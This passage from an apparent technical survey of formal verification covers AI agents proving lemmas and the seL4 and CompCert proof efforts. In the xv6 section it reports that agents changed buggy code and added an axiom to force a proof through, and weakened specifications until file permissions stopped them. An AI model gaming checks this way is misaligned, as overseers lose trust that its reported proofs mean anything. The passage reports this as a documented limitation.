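Adding Sledgehammer raised the rate by 19 points, so the language model had not made it redundant. The system still proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose original proofs exceeded ten lines. It usually failed because it invented a lemma; in the unsuccessful attempts that He and colleagues analysed, 60% of the steps Isabelle rejected cited a fact that did not exist.

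### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can search files, edit them and run programs, then use the results to decide what to do next. This lets it look up a lemma instead of guessing its name. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists earlier systems for Coq that proved 19.4% of 501 CompCert theorems in 2020 and 48.3% of a smaller CompCert sample in 2024. The paper's own system gives Claude Code, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic, one lemma at a time. If Coq rejects the proof, the agent receives the error message and the proof goal where it failed, and may try again up to 30 times.

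The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. One Iris lemma can take an expert days to prove. The agent took about 380 hours of model time in total and proved 79% of the lemmas at the first attempt. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages, of which earlier systems had proved about one in eight.

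These proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues cut the agent off from the internet and found that, apart from trivial cases, its proofs differed from the originals. Their test in Lean is better evidence against memorisation, because the agent proved all 72 lemmas it was given and nobody had yet proved them in Lean, although Coq versions of the same material existed. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent specifically for Coq that proved 90.3% of a sample from several Coq projects. It still proved more than 90% on a project published after the language model's release, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

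A more serious limitation is that people had already done much of the work, because the agents received correct statements in a sensible order, with all the earlier lemmas available. *SeVerus* (2026) raises the same point about Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Agents solve more than 80% of a benchmark of 849 Verus proof tasks from real projects, but the benchmark doesn't show how well they would do if nobody had yet worked out the auxiliary lemmas and invariants.

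### Whole projects

In a project from autumn 2026, agents had to do more than fill in missing proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines. The agents wrote most of the Coq proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long. The project took 102 days, including developing the framework for reasoning about the hardware, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

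The two researchers designed the overall argument, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. When they gave an agent a problem they did not fully understand, it could spend days producing lemmas without getting closer to a proof. They then discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each.

The kernel would not have caught some failures. One agent couldn't prove a function correct because the function had a bug. Without noticing the bug, the agent changed the code and added an axiom that made the problem go away. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about crashes was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that nobody had read in full. Agents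 also weakened specifications to make proofs easier, until the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files and told the agents which ones they could edit.

The other project moved CompCert from Coq to Lean, partly because so much AI work on proofs takes place in Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, many of them with proofs that Lean can check. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says the manuscripts include a reported proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, with a Lean formalisation. Mathematicians still have to check the argument themselves when a result comes without a formal proof.

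Wang and colleagues completed the port in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents at once. The part of CompCert they translated has 149,038 lines of Coq. Agents translated the definitions and theorem statements, and other agents compared these with the originals before large-scale work on the proofs began. The first comparison found 1,091 theorems whose statements had turned into "True". Lean had accepted the files, and these statements would have been trivial to prove. The finished port proves all 4,908 recorded obligations, but no formal proof shows that its definitions match CompCert's. The evidence that they match is from reviews and from tests in which both compilers produced identical intermediate code for more than 18,000 programs.

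This was a translation of an existing proof, so it doesn't show that agents could have designed CompCert. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents could improve it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours with each version of the compiler and asked it to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness theorem intact. On a set of 29 small programs, the improved Lean compiler cut running time by 11.7% relative to the original CompCert, and the improved Coq compiler cut it by 2.3%. Each version had only one run, so it is hard to know whether Lean itself caused the larger improvement.

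Agents may also need less of the automation that people rely on. People using Iris call `iFrame`, a tactic that searches for a way to match the resources a proof has with those it needs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had their agents spell out the matching instead, because proofs without a search take less time to check, which let the agents try more ideas per hour. Such proofs are tedious to write and break easily. The theorem is about the compiled program, so any change to xv6's source code can shift addresses throughout the proof. Each time this happened, an agent repaired the proof within several hours.

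## What the seL4 proof used and what it had to build

The NICTA group began the seL4 proof in April 2005 with a mature proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, and a theory of refinement already in textbooks. The group still had to develop a way to read C code into Isabelle, a usable model of C's memory, and rules for refinement proofs about a program as large as seL4. This took about 9 of the proof's 20 person-years.

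### Three descriptions of one microkernel

seL4 controls access to memory and other resources with capabilities. A capability is a token, kept where only the microkernel can change it, that entitles a program to use one object in certain ways. Objects include page tables and thread control blocks, which record the state of a thread. Free memory is an object too, known as untyped memory. A program with a capability to a block of untyped memory can ask the microkernel to turn part of it into, say, a thread control block, and receives a capability to the new object. The microkernel records which capabilities came from which, so that it can find and cancel them later.

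The abstract specification represents this record as a tree, using ordinary mathematical sets, lists and functions. The executable specification uses a doubly linked list, in which each entry points to both its neighbours, and adds some information about levels in the tree. It also requires every capability to fit into 64 bits, but the position of each field is fixed only in the C code.

The executable specification started as a program in Haskell, a functional programming language. Klein and colleagues chose Haskell because it was workable both for operating-system developers, who tend to work up from the hardware, and for verification researchers, who tend to work down from a simple model. They connected the Haskell program to a hardware simulator and ran real user programs on it, which let them try out the design early. A tool then translated the Haskell into Isabelle. Nobody has to trust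 this translation, because the final theorem relates the C code to the abstract specification, and Haskell does not appear in it.

The team wrote the C version by hand in about two person-months. Running the Haskell directly would have required a runtime system much larger than seL4 itself, and generating C from it would have ruled out most fine-tuning for speed.

```
abstract specification      4,900 lines of Isabelle
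   ↑ first refinement       110,000 lines of proof, 8 person-years
executable specification    13,000 lines of Isabelle, from 5,700 of Haskell
   ↑ second refinement      55,000 lines of proof, under 3 person-years
C code                      8,700 lines
```

The second refinement took less effort because the Haskell program was deliberately low-level. It already contained most of the C code's data structures and algorithms, so most of the difficult reasoning went into the first refinement.

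### Why seL4 can safely reuse memory

The proof uses more than 150 invariants. Some are simple, for instance that no object sits at address 0. The hardest ones concern how seL4 itself works, and one group explains why the microkernel can reuse memory.

A program that has created objects in a block of untyped memory may later need to reuse the block for something else. If a pointer to an old object survived, the microkernel might later read part of a page table as if it were a thread control block. Searching all of memory for such pointers would be slow, so seL4 only checks whether the block's capability has any children in the tree, which takes one pointer comparison.

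Klein and colleagues give a simplified version of the argument that this check is enough. It relies on three invariants. An object is live if it contains references to other objects.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{existence:}\quad & x \text{ is live} \implies \text{some capability points to } x\\
\text{ancestry:}\quad & c \text{ points to } x \text{ and } x \text{ lies in the block of } u \implies c \text{ descends from } u\\
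\text{symmetry:}\quad & y \text{ refers to } x \implies x \text{ contains a reference that leads back to } y
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose u has no children, but some object y still refers to an object x in the block. By symmetry, x contains a reference, so x is live. By existence, some capability points to x, and by ancestry that capability descends from u. So u has a child, which contradicts the assumption. A similar invariant rules out leftover capabilities to smaller, still untyped pieces of the block.

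The argument is short, but the invariants must hold after every operation of the microkernel. When seL4 creates an object, for example, ancestry still holds because the new capability goes into the tree below u. The team also had to prove that operations unrelated to memory management do not break ancestry. Proving the invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement, and matching the steps of the two specifications took the other 20%.

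### The frameworks

In the first phase of the project, the verification team worked mostly on frameworks and libraries while the developers wrote an early version of the Haskell program.

The project produced a parser that turns C source code into Isabelle definitions. It covers a large subset of the 1999 C standard, but the programmers could not use `goto`, call functions through pointers, or take the address of a local variable. C does not specify the order of the calls in `f() + g()`, so the parser generates a proof obligation that neither function has side effects, which Isabelle discharges automatically. The parser also requires a proof, for every pointer access, that the pointer is aligned and not null.

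Harvey Tuch's memory model treats memory as a function m from addresses to bytes. On a processor that stores the lowest byte first, the 32-bit unsigned integer at address p is

$$m(p) + 2^8\, m(p+1) + 2^{16}\, m(p+2) + 2^{24}\, m(p+3).$$

This byte-level model can describe operating-system code that does arithmetic on addresses and reads the same bytes as different types. Using it directly would be tedious, because after a write to any other object, a proof about a four-byte integer would have to show that none of the integer's bytes had changed. Tuch therefore derived a second layer from it, in which memory looks like a collection of typed objects. Proofs about code that respects C's types can work in this layer and ignore the bytes.

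Tuch's work also included a version of separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others had introduced a few years earlier. In this logic, the formula P ∗ Q means that memory divides into two non-overlapping parts, one satisfying P and the other Q. If code turns P into P′ and touches nothing else, it also turns P ∗ Q into P′ ∗ Q, so a proof about one data structure does not have to mention the others.

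The team also needed a way to write both specifications as programs inside Isabelle's logic, where functions cannot modify state. It represented each step as a function that takes a state and returns a set of possible outcomes, each with a result and a new state. If the set has several members, the specification leaves the choice between them open. The function also returns a flag that records whether the step can fail. Programmers call this a state monad.

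For such programs the team defined a relation called correspondence. An abstract program a corresponds to a concrete program c under the conditions P and Q if the following holds: whenever both start in related states that satisfy P and Q, every outcome of c has a matching outcome of a, and the new states are again related. Leaving aside results and failures, the rule for putting two steps in sequence is

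$$\frac{a_1 \sim_{P,Q} c_1 \qquad a_2 \sim_{P',Q'} c_2 \qquad \{P\}\,a_1\,\{P'\} \qquad \{Q\}\,c_1\,\{Q'\}}{a_1;a_2\ \sim_{P,Q}\ c_1;c_2}$$

The expression {P} a₁ {P′} is a Hoare triple. It means that if P holds before a₁ runs, P′ holds afterwards. The rule lets a team prove refinement for small fragments and combine the results. It also moves part of the proof into the Hoare triples, which are easier to prove because each concerns only one of the two programs.

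*Mind the Gap* (Simon Winwood and colleagues, 2009) describes a further framework, which extends correspondence to relate monadic programs to C code. With it, the team could rely on invariants of the executable specification and did not have to prove any about the C code.

| Built for seL4 | Theory or tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C parser | tool | translates source code into Isabelle |
| Semantics of the C subset | both | defines what the language means, in a form that proofs can use |
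| Tuch's memory model | both | explains how typed objects relate to bytes, and makes proofs about them practical |
| Monadic refinement calculus | both | adds rules for splitting large proofs to an old theory |
| *Mind the Gap* framework | mostly tool | applies the calculus to C |
| Haskell translator | tool | produces the executable specification |
| Bitfield generator | tool | writes C code for packed data, with a specification and a proof |

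Other people might sort some of these items differently, and the published accounts give a single figure of 9 person-years for all of them, so the share spent on theory is unknown. But the table does not fit the simplest version of the maturity thesis. Isabelle was good enough to build on in 2005, but it could not verify a C program of this size without additions. The memory model in particular was new research, although it applied known ideas to a difficult language and did not depend on a theoretical breakthrough.

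The proof assistant was indispensable. Klein writes in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010) that the proof was too large for anyone on the team to keep entirely in their head. It was also far too long and technical to check by hand.

### A design that people could verify

Verification is easier when a program consists of separate modules, but cutting a microkernel down to the essentials leaves parts that depend heavily on one another. The team therefore looked for other ways to simplify the proof when it designed seL4.

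If an interrupt can arrive between two steps of a microkernel operation, the first step has to leave the system in a state that every interrupt handler can work with, and the handlers have to preserve whatever the second step relies on. seL4 mostly avoids this problem by handling one event at a time with interrupts disabled. Only the longest operations, such as deleting an object, contain preemption points, where the microkernel checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If there is one, the microkernel stores its progress in the object or in the last capability to it, handles the interrupt, and restarts the operation, repeating its initial checks. The proof therefore never has to consider an interrupt handler running in the middle of another operation.

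seL4 leaves memory policy to programs, which determine how much memory each one gets by passing around capabilities to untyped memory. The proof therefore has to show that this mechanism works, for example that new objects lie inside their block of memory and do not overlap, but not that any program's policy is sensible.

Most system calls also run in two phases. The microkernel first checks the arguments and the caller's authority, then carries out the operation, which can no longer fail. These calls therefore leave no half-finished work to undo, and Isabelle can automate much of the proof for the first phase because that phase changes no state.

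Some of these choices would have made sense without a proof. Earlier microkernels in the same family also ran mostly without interruption, because this made them faster on average. seL4 stayed fast too, taking 224 processor cycles to send a message in 2009, compared with 206 on the same board for OKL4, a related microkernel with hand-written assembly code. But the 224-cycle result came from seL4's hand-optimised fastpath, which the proof did not yet cover.

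The effect on worst-case delays was larger. The first analysis found that an interrupt might have to wait about a second. After a partial redesign, the team could guarantee a limit of 481 microseconds, though by 2014 it had not verified all the changes. The team estimated that seL4 could reach about 60 microseconds if it did not have to be verified. That would take more preemption points, which would require extra invariants, most of them hard to prove.

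### Defects and the cost of changes

The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Around half of them fixed bugs, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had found 16 defects in the C code before the C proof began in earnest, and the proof found another 144.

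None of these 144 were errors in the underlying algorithms, which the first refinement had already checked. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case the ARM interrupt controller returned the value 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one piece of code compared the result with NULL, which is 0. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the microkernel or created a security hole. The fastpath also had defects in rare cases. Fixing them raised the time per message from 224 to 259 cycles, and later optimisation reduced it to 227.

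Each change to the code requires the team to repair the proofs it affects.

| Change | Time to implement | Time to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing calls | 1 day | under a week |
| Redesigned scheduling queue | not reported | 9 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
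| Reply capabilities | not reported | about 1 person-year |

The last row shows why the size of a change is a poor guide to the work it requires. A reply capability lets the receiver of a message answer the sender once. The microkernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Adding reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code, but until then seL4 had tightly restricted when capabilities could appear and disappear, and many invariants relied on those restrictions. Some of the conditions the new code needed turned out to be false, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole microkernel.

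The proof sometimes made changes easier. One optimisation shrank from about 20 lines to a single line because an invariant showed the rest was unnecessary.

### The accounts and the forecast

The 2014 accounts of Klein and colleagues divide the work as follows. They describe these figures as rough, conservative estimates.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and documentation | 2 |
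| C code | 0.2 |
| Frameworks, tools, automation and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Executable specification | 0.2 |
| First refinement | 8 |
| Second refinement | 3 |

Without the prototype and the C code, this comes to 20.5 person-years, close to the 20 reported in 2009. In 2010, Klein gave a total of about 25, including early explorations and models that the team later dropped. About 12 of those went into verifying seL4 itself. The Trustworthy Systems research group's *Proof Statistics* page also gives 25 but counts design and implementation in that total. In all these accounts, roughly half the effort or a little more went into the proof specific to seL4.

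In 2009 the team expected that verifying a new microkernel with the same methods would take 6 person-years, 14 fewer than the original 20. Nine of those 14 had gone into frameworks and tools that now exist. The other 5 would come from reducing the kernel-specific work from 11 person-years to 6, through experience and maybe in part through a more settled design. Adding page tables and reply capabilities during the project took between 2.5 and 3 person-years of repeated verification, much of which a team could avoid if it knew from the start what it wanted to build.

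This is a forecast by the people who did the work, not a measurement. A year later Klein was more cautious and predicted "10, maybe 8" person-years. The later proof of the fastpath gives a rough check. Using the existing frameworks, one experienced engineer verified its 287 lines in about 5 person-months. That is almost exactly the same effort per line as the seL4-specific part of the original proof took. The comparison doesn't support the forecast, but it doesn't refute it either, because the fastpath is unusually dense code and required new proof techniques.

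Larger systems may also take disproportionately more effort to verify. Klein, Andronick and colleagues found in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017) that the effort a proof takes grows in proportion to its length, and that its length grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If this pattern held for whole projects, doubling the specification would quadruple the work. They do not claim to be able to predict effort reliably.

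#### Comparison with certification

The 2009 paper compared seL4 with software certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. It gave a rule of thumb that certification at the second-highest level costs $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4. In 2014 Klein and colleagues corrected this "embarrassing typo" to $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million.

They put the cost of seL4 at $362 per line, including design and code, so the correction reduces its advantage from a factor of about 28 to less than 3. Klein's figure of about $700 per line for the full 25 person-years makes the advantage smaller still. Klein also concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because certification mostly concerns security properties and involves more than verification.

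A standard estimating program predicts that developing seL4 without any proof would take 4 person-years, while seL4 with its proof took 22.7. In 2017 Klein and colleagues described the verification as about five times as expensive as good conventional engineering. An earlier claim that it was only twice as expensive relied on the forecast for repeating the project.

### Security proofs

After 2009 the team proved security properties of the abstract specification and used refinement to carry them over to the code.

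This worked well for integrity, the property that no program can change data without authorisation. The proof took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimates is about a tenth of what a direct proof about the C code would have taken.

Confidentiality was harder because refinement does not always preserve it. The abstract specification let the scheduler pick any runnable thread, so an implementation could pick one thread when a secret bit was 0 and another when it was 1. Both choices satisfied the specification, but anyone who saw which thread ran would learn the bit. The team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and update the earlier proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. Changing the scheduler took another 1.8 person-months, and the confidentiality proof took 20.4. The result does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation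 takes.

These proofs uncovered many ways for information to leak between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Klein and colleagues do not count these leaks as code defects, since a system designer can prevent them by using one of the safe configurations defined in the theorem.

### The proofs since then

The proofs have grown with the microkernel, from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to more than 600,000 in 2017. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick 2022) reports more than a million. The team reruns the proofs automatically after code changes to see which ones need repair.

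The original theorem covered one 32-bit ARM processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs of functional correctness for 64-bit Intel processors and ARM's virtualisation extensions, and proofs of both functional correctness and security for 64-bit RISC-V. Slides from the 2024 seL4 summit count 18 of 32 configurations as verified. According to the project's list of verified configurations, security proofs for 64-bit ARM and proofs for a version with stronger real-time features are still in progress. None of the verified configurations covers start-up or the hardware that controls which memory a device can access.

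Lack of funding has been one reason for the gaps. In its 2022 *seL4 verification roadmap*, Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, reported funding for the invariants of the 64-bit ARM version but not for its two refinement proofs. The frameworks were more than a decade old by then, but using them still required paid staff.

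## What the CompCert proof used and what it had to build

By 2009 the CompCert proof had taken about 3 person-years, compared with 20 for seL4. seL4 is a C program, so the NICTA group needed a parser, a memory model and a refinement framework before it could reason about the code in Isabelle. Leroy and his colleagues instead wrote the verified parts of CompCert as functions in Coq and proved theorems about those functions directly. They still had to define formally how programs behave in C, in assembly and in every intermediate language.

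### Fourteen passes through eight languages

CompCert translates a program in small steps, called passes. Nine of them move the program from one language to the next.

| From | To | What the pass does |
|---|---|---|
| Clight | C#minor | makes the effects of C's types explicit and simplifies loops |
| C#minor | Cminor | decides which variables need an address in memory |
| Cminor | CminorSel | chooses operations that the processor offers |
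| CminorSel | RTL | turns nested statements into a graph of simple instructions |
| RTL | LTL | assigns variables to processor registers or stack slots |
| LTL | LTLin | arranges the graph as a list |
| LTLin | Linear | adds moves to and from the stack and around function calls |
| Linear | Mach | fixes the layout of each function's stack memory |
| Mach | PowerPC assembly | expands each instruction into real ones |

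The other five improve the program without changing its language. They compute constants in advance, remove repeated calculations, move calculations to better places (lazy code motion), shorten chains of jumps, and reorder instructions for speed (scheduling). Leroy and Jean-Baptiste Tristan had verified lazy code motion and scheduling separately and, as of 2009, had not yet merged them into the compiler.

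Each language has its own formal semantics, and each pass has its own proof. Semantic preservation is transitive, like refinement, so the theorems for the passes combine into one theorem for the whole compiler.

Eight intermediate languages is a lot for a compiler, and many of them differ only slightly. In *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), Leroy explains that the small differences record what one pass guarantees to the next. For example, a function may by convention overwrite certain registers, so its caller must not keep values it still needs there. LTL's semantics sets those registers to a special undefined value at every call. If register allocation left a needed value in one of them, the translated program would lose it, and the proof for that pass would fail.

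Small passes also made the proofs shorter. The 2006 version assigned registers, moved values to and from the stack and applied the calling conventions in a single pass. Splitting that pass in two simplified the proofs. But the definitions of some languages had to account for later passes. Mach's semantics, for instance, refers to return addresses that don't exist until the assembly code is generated. Leroy considered this uncomfortable and left finding a better method as an open problem.

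### One step of a simulation

The proof for each pass is a forward simulation, as in seL4, but it runs in the other direction. The seL4 proof matched every step of the concrete system with an abstract step. CompCert's proofs match every step of the source program with steps of the compiled one, which is enough because the compiled code is deterministic. In the simplest case the rule is

$$S_1 \sim S_2\ \text{ and }\ S_1 \xrightarrow{\,t\,} S_1' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \exists S_2'.\ \ S_2 \xrightarrow{\,t\,} S_2'\ \text{ and }\ S_1' \sim S_2'.$$

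```
source program      S1  ──t──▶  S1'
                    ∼            ∼
compiled program    S2  ──t──▶  S2'
```

Here t is the trace of the step's inputs and outputs, and ∼ is the chosen relation between states. For each source step, the compiled program must be able to take a step that has the same trace and ends in a related state. Most steps only calculate something, so their trace is empty.

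Some passes delete instructions, so the compiled program sometimes takes no step when the source program does. If the proofs allowed this without limit, a source program could run forever through instructions that do nothing while the compiled program never took a step. CompCert's proofs therefore attach a measure, such as a natural number, to each source state and require it to fall whenever the compiled program takes no step. For the pass that shortens chains of jumps, the measure is the number of empty instructions immediately ahead. A natural number can't fall forever, so the compiled program must eventually take a step.

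### Register allocation

RTL programs can use as many variables as they like, but a processor has a fixed number of registers. Register allocation decides where each variable goes, and two variables may share a register if the program never needs both at once. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, a set of slides, works through a program that averages the numbers in a table. Here it is before and after the pass:

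```
    s = 0.0                        f1 = 0.0
    i = 0                          r3 = 0
L:  if (i >= size) goto E      L:  if (r3 >= r2) goto E
    a = i << 2                     r4 = r3 << 2
    b = load(tbl, a)               r4 = load(r1, r4)
    c = float(b)                   f2 = float(r4)
    s = s + c                      f1 = f1 + f2
    i = i + 1                      r3 = r3 + 1
    goto L                         goto L
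E:  d = float(size)            E:  f2 = float(r2)
    e = s / d                      f1 = f1 / f2
    return e                       return f1
```

Nine variables fit into six registers. For instance, `a` and `b` share r4 because the program doesn't use `a` after loading `b`.

The compiler first works out which variables are live at each point, meaning that the program may still read their current value. It does this backwards. For an instruction that computes r from some arguments, and whose result the program later uses,

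$$\text{live before} = (\text{live after} \setminus \{r\}) \cup \text{arguments}.$$

The variables `tbl`, `size`, `i` and `s` are live both before and after `b = load(tbl, a)`, while `a` is live only before it and `b` only after it. The proof requires only that the computed sets contain every live variable. If they contain extra ones, the compiled program may be slower, but it won't be wrong.

Next the compiler builds a graph with a node for each variable. Whenever an instruction assigns to a variable, the compiler connects that variable to all the others that are live afterwards. So `b` gets edges to `tbl`, `size`, `i` and `s`, but not to `a`. To choose registers, the compiler colours the graph so that connected nodes get different colours, where each colour is a register or a stack slot.

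#### An unverified search and a verified check

CompCert colours the graph with a method that George and Appel published in 1996. The code is ordinary OCaml, full of linked lists that it modifies in place, and nobody proved it correct. A short checker written in Coq inspects the result φ, which gives each variable x its location φ(x). The central test is

$$\text{for every edge } (x, y):\quad \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(y).$$

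The checker also confirms that integers and floating-point numbers go to the right kind of register, and that the allocator has used only permitted locations. If any test fails, compilation stops. If a bug in the OCaml code put `a` into r3 along with `i`, the instruction `a = i << 2` would overwrite the loop counter. The checker would reject this colouring because the graph has an edge between `a` and `i`.

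In the slides, Leroy describes the correctness proof of this checker as "trivial". The checker checks that the two ends of every edge have different colours, which is almost exactly what the proof needs. A direct proof would have to follow the colouring algorithm through all its changes to the graph, although most of the algorithm's complexity is there to make the compiled program fast rather than correct. A colouring that gave every variable its own stack slot would pass the check, and the program would be correct but slow, because memory is slower than registers.

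This applies the idea behind LCF-style proof and Sledgehammer inside a compiler, with a small trusted program checking what untrusted code finds. Leroy states the general rule that an unverified translator together with a verified checker counts as a verified compiler, because the theorem only concerns code that the compiler delivers. CompCert uses the same method to choose the order of instructions when it turns the graph into a list. The checker for that step only confirms that every reachable instruction appears and that none appears twice.

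Sandrine Blazy, Benoît Robillard and Andrew Appel published a direct proof of register allocation in 2010, but when CompCert got a new register allocator in 2013, it again relied on checking. The drawbacks of checking are that it takes time in every compilation and that nothing guarantees the colouring code will always produce an acceptable result.

#### Why the translated program does the same thing

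A valid colouring is only half of the proof, which must also show that the two programs behave alike. Write E(x) for the value of variable x in the original program and R(ℓ) for the contents of location ℓ in the translated one. An obvious relation between their states would be E(x) = R(φ(x)) for every variable x. This fails in the example as soon as the program loads `b`, because r4 then holds `b` and the old value of `a` is gone. The relation that works is

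$$E(x) = R(\varphi(x))\quad\text{for every } x \text{ that is live at this point.}$$

Before the step `b = load(tbl, a)`, `tbl` and `a` are live, so both programs read the same address. Their memories are also equal, so they load the same value, and the relation holds for `b`. Any other variable y that is live after the step was also live before it, so its two values agreed. The graph has an edge between y and `b`, so y is not in r4 and the load hasn't overwritten it. The relation therefore holds after the step. The proof handles the other kinds of instruction in much the same way.

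Compilers had allocated registers by colouring graphs since the early 1980s, but Leroy had never seen this relation spelled out in the compiler literature.

### New definitions and old methods

The largest new piece of theory was a model of memory, which Leroy and Blazy described in 2008. It treats memory as a collection of separate blocks, one for each variable or array that needs an address. A pointer is a pair (b, δ) of a block and a distance in bytes from its start. Suppose a program stores a value v at (b, δ) and then reads from (b′, δ′). Leaving aside conversions between number sizes, the result is

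$$\begin{cases} v & \text{if place and size are the same,}\\ \text{what was there before} & \text{if the two areas do not overlap,}\\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Tuch's model for seL4 would return actual bytes in the third case, but CompCert's model hides them so that a program can't build a pointer out of numbers. A compiler rearranges memory, for example when it moves a variable into a register, and a program that built pointers from numbers might then behave differently. Because of this restriction, the 2009 model could not describe some common C code, such as a routine that copies any structure byte by byte. It was also unsuitable for seL4, which converts integers to pointers.

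The model assumed unlimited memory as well. Compiled code can need more stack space than its source program, because variables that don't fit into registers go to the stack. The theorem therefore did not guarantee that a program that ran safely within N bytes would still have enough stack after compilation. Leroy thought this weakened the result significantly and suggested proving a limit on stack use for the compiled code instead.

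The second new element was a style of semantics based on single steps and traces. The group later adopted it throughout, replacing the different style that the 2006 proof had used for Cminor and some other languages. Appel and Blazy devised the version for Cminor, in which each state also includes what remains to be done. A single proof method then covered both programs that finish and programs that run forever, as control software usually does.

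Most of the rest already existed. The method for computing live variables dates from 1973, and other groups had already verified it by machine. Simulation was a standard technique. Leroy calls the passes "textbook compiler technology from the early 1990's" and says that the proof needed only elementary methods. So CompCert, like seL4, required new definitions but no theoretical breakthrough. Nobody could have stated the theorem without those definitions.

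### What Coq supplied

Four features of Coq did most of the work.

The first is the inductive predicate, a relation defined by a list of rules. A typical rule for RTL says that if the instruction at point l is r = op(x, y), with l′ as its successor, and op gives v for the current values of x and y, then

$$(l, R, M) \longrightarrow (l', R\{r \leftarrow v\}, M),$$

where R holds the variables and M the memory. A few dozen rules like this define a language. To prove something about every possible step, the user considers each rule in turn.

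The CompCert proof also relied on the fact that Coq's functions are programs. The function that checks graph colourings runs during compilation, and the proof refers to that same function. But Coq functions can't modify data in place, so the CompCert group had to rewrite textbook algorithms and use balanced trees where other compilers use arrays or hash tables.

Extraction, the third feature, turns Coq functions into OCaml code and leaves out the parts that exist only for the proof. The resulting code was sometimes longer or slower than necessary. If a function compared two values with five possible forms each and treated one combination specially, the OCaml code could contain 24 copies of the default answer. In two other places extraction made the program repeat a slow calculation, and the group fixed the OCaml code by hand with patches that Coq had not checked.

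The fourth is a set of automatic procedures. `omega` proves facts of linear arithmetic, `congruence` handles equational reasoning, and `eauto` searches for chains of lemmas. They did not work well together, and users often had to rearrange a goal before one of them applied. Leroy writes that most proofs were sequences of tactics entered by hand. He found this "surprisingly addictive, in a videogame kind of way", but said the scripts are notoriously hard to read. He thought a Coq expert could have written better tactics, and expected the scripts to shrink a lot if Coq gained a modern SMT solver.

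CompCert made little use of the richer parts of Coq's logic. Most of the proof is first-order, so it does not quantify over functions or properties. Types that depend on values appear in only a few places, where they save users from proving the same invariant again for each function. This makes it less likely that CompCert depended on a feature unique to Coq's logic.

Coq itself was not fully ready when the project began. In an interview with Kamburjan (2024), *On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation*, Blazy recalls that extraction was brand new and "not usable on our compiler at all". Coq's automatically generated induction principles didn't suit the group's semantics, so they wrote some by hand, which was error-prone. Coq also lacked libraries of efficient data structures until other people developed them. Some of the tools that made CompCert possible therefore matured during the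 project, which counts against a version of the maturity thesis in which finished tools came first.

### The accounts

| Stage | Lines of Coq | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Cminor to PowerPC, 2009 account | 37,000 | 2 |
| Clight to PowerPC, 2009 account | 42,000 | 3 |
| Extended compiler, 2011 | 50,000 | 4 |

Of the 42,000 lines, 14% (about 5,900) define the compiler's algorithms, 10% define the semantics of the languages, and 76% are proof. A typical pass takes between 1,500 and 3,000 lines, including its proof. About 10,000 lines are shared infrastructure, such as machine arithmetic and the memory model.

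Work on CompCert proceeded at 14,000 lines per person-year, only somewhat faster than on seL4, where 200,000 lines took 20 person-years. Lines in two different proof assistants aren't strictly comparable, but CompCert seems to have taken less effort mainly because its proof was much shorter. A compiler also divides into passes that can be verified one at a time, whereas every operation of seL4 had to preserve the same large set of invariants.

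Adapting the compiler's back end to ARM processors took only about three weeks and affected less than 15% of the development. The group had worried that changes to the semantics would break its proof scripts, but it reused large parts of them because it had divided the proofs into many small lemmas.

The code CompCert produced was fast enough to be useful. On a small set of test programs, it ran more than twice as fast as code from GCC without optimisation and 12% slower than code from GCC at `-O2`.

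### Testing with Csmith

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs that each print a checksum. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the results, and suspect any compiler whose output differs from the majority. This works only if the C standard allows a single answer, so Csmith has to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC.

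CompCert had bugs too. Version 1.6 miscompiled this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert's code returned 0 because it did not treat the comparison as signed. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which prepared C programs for the verified passes. In response, Leroy extended the proof to cover the conversions involved.

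Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description omitted this limit, so the compiler could produce code with a number that was too large. The assembler caught the error. The proof was correct, but it was about a processor that accepted larger numbers than the real one. Leroy had worried most about this kind of error.

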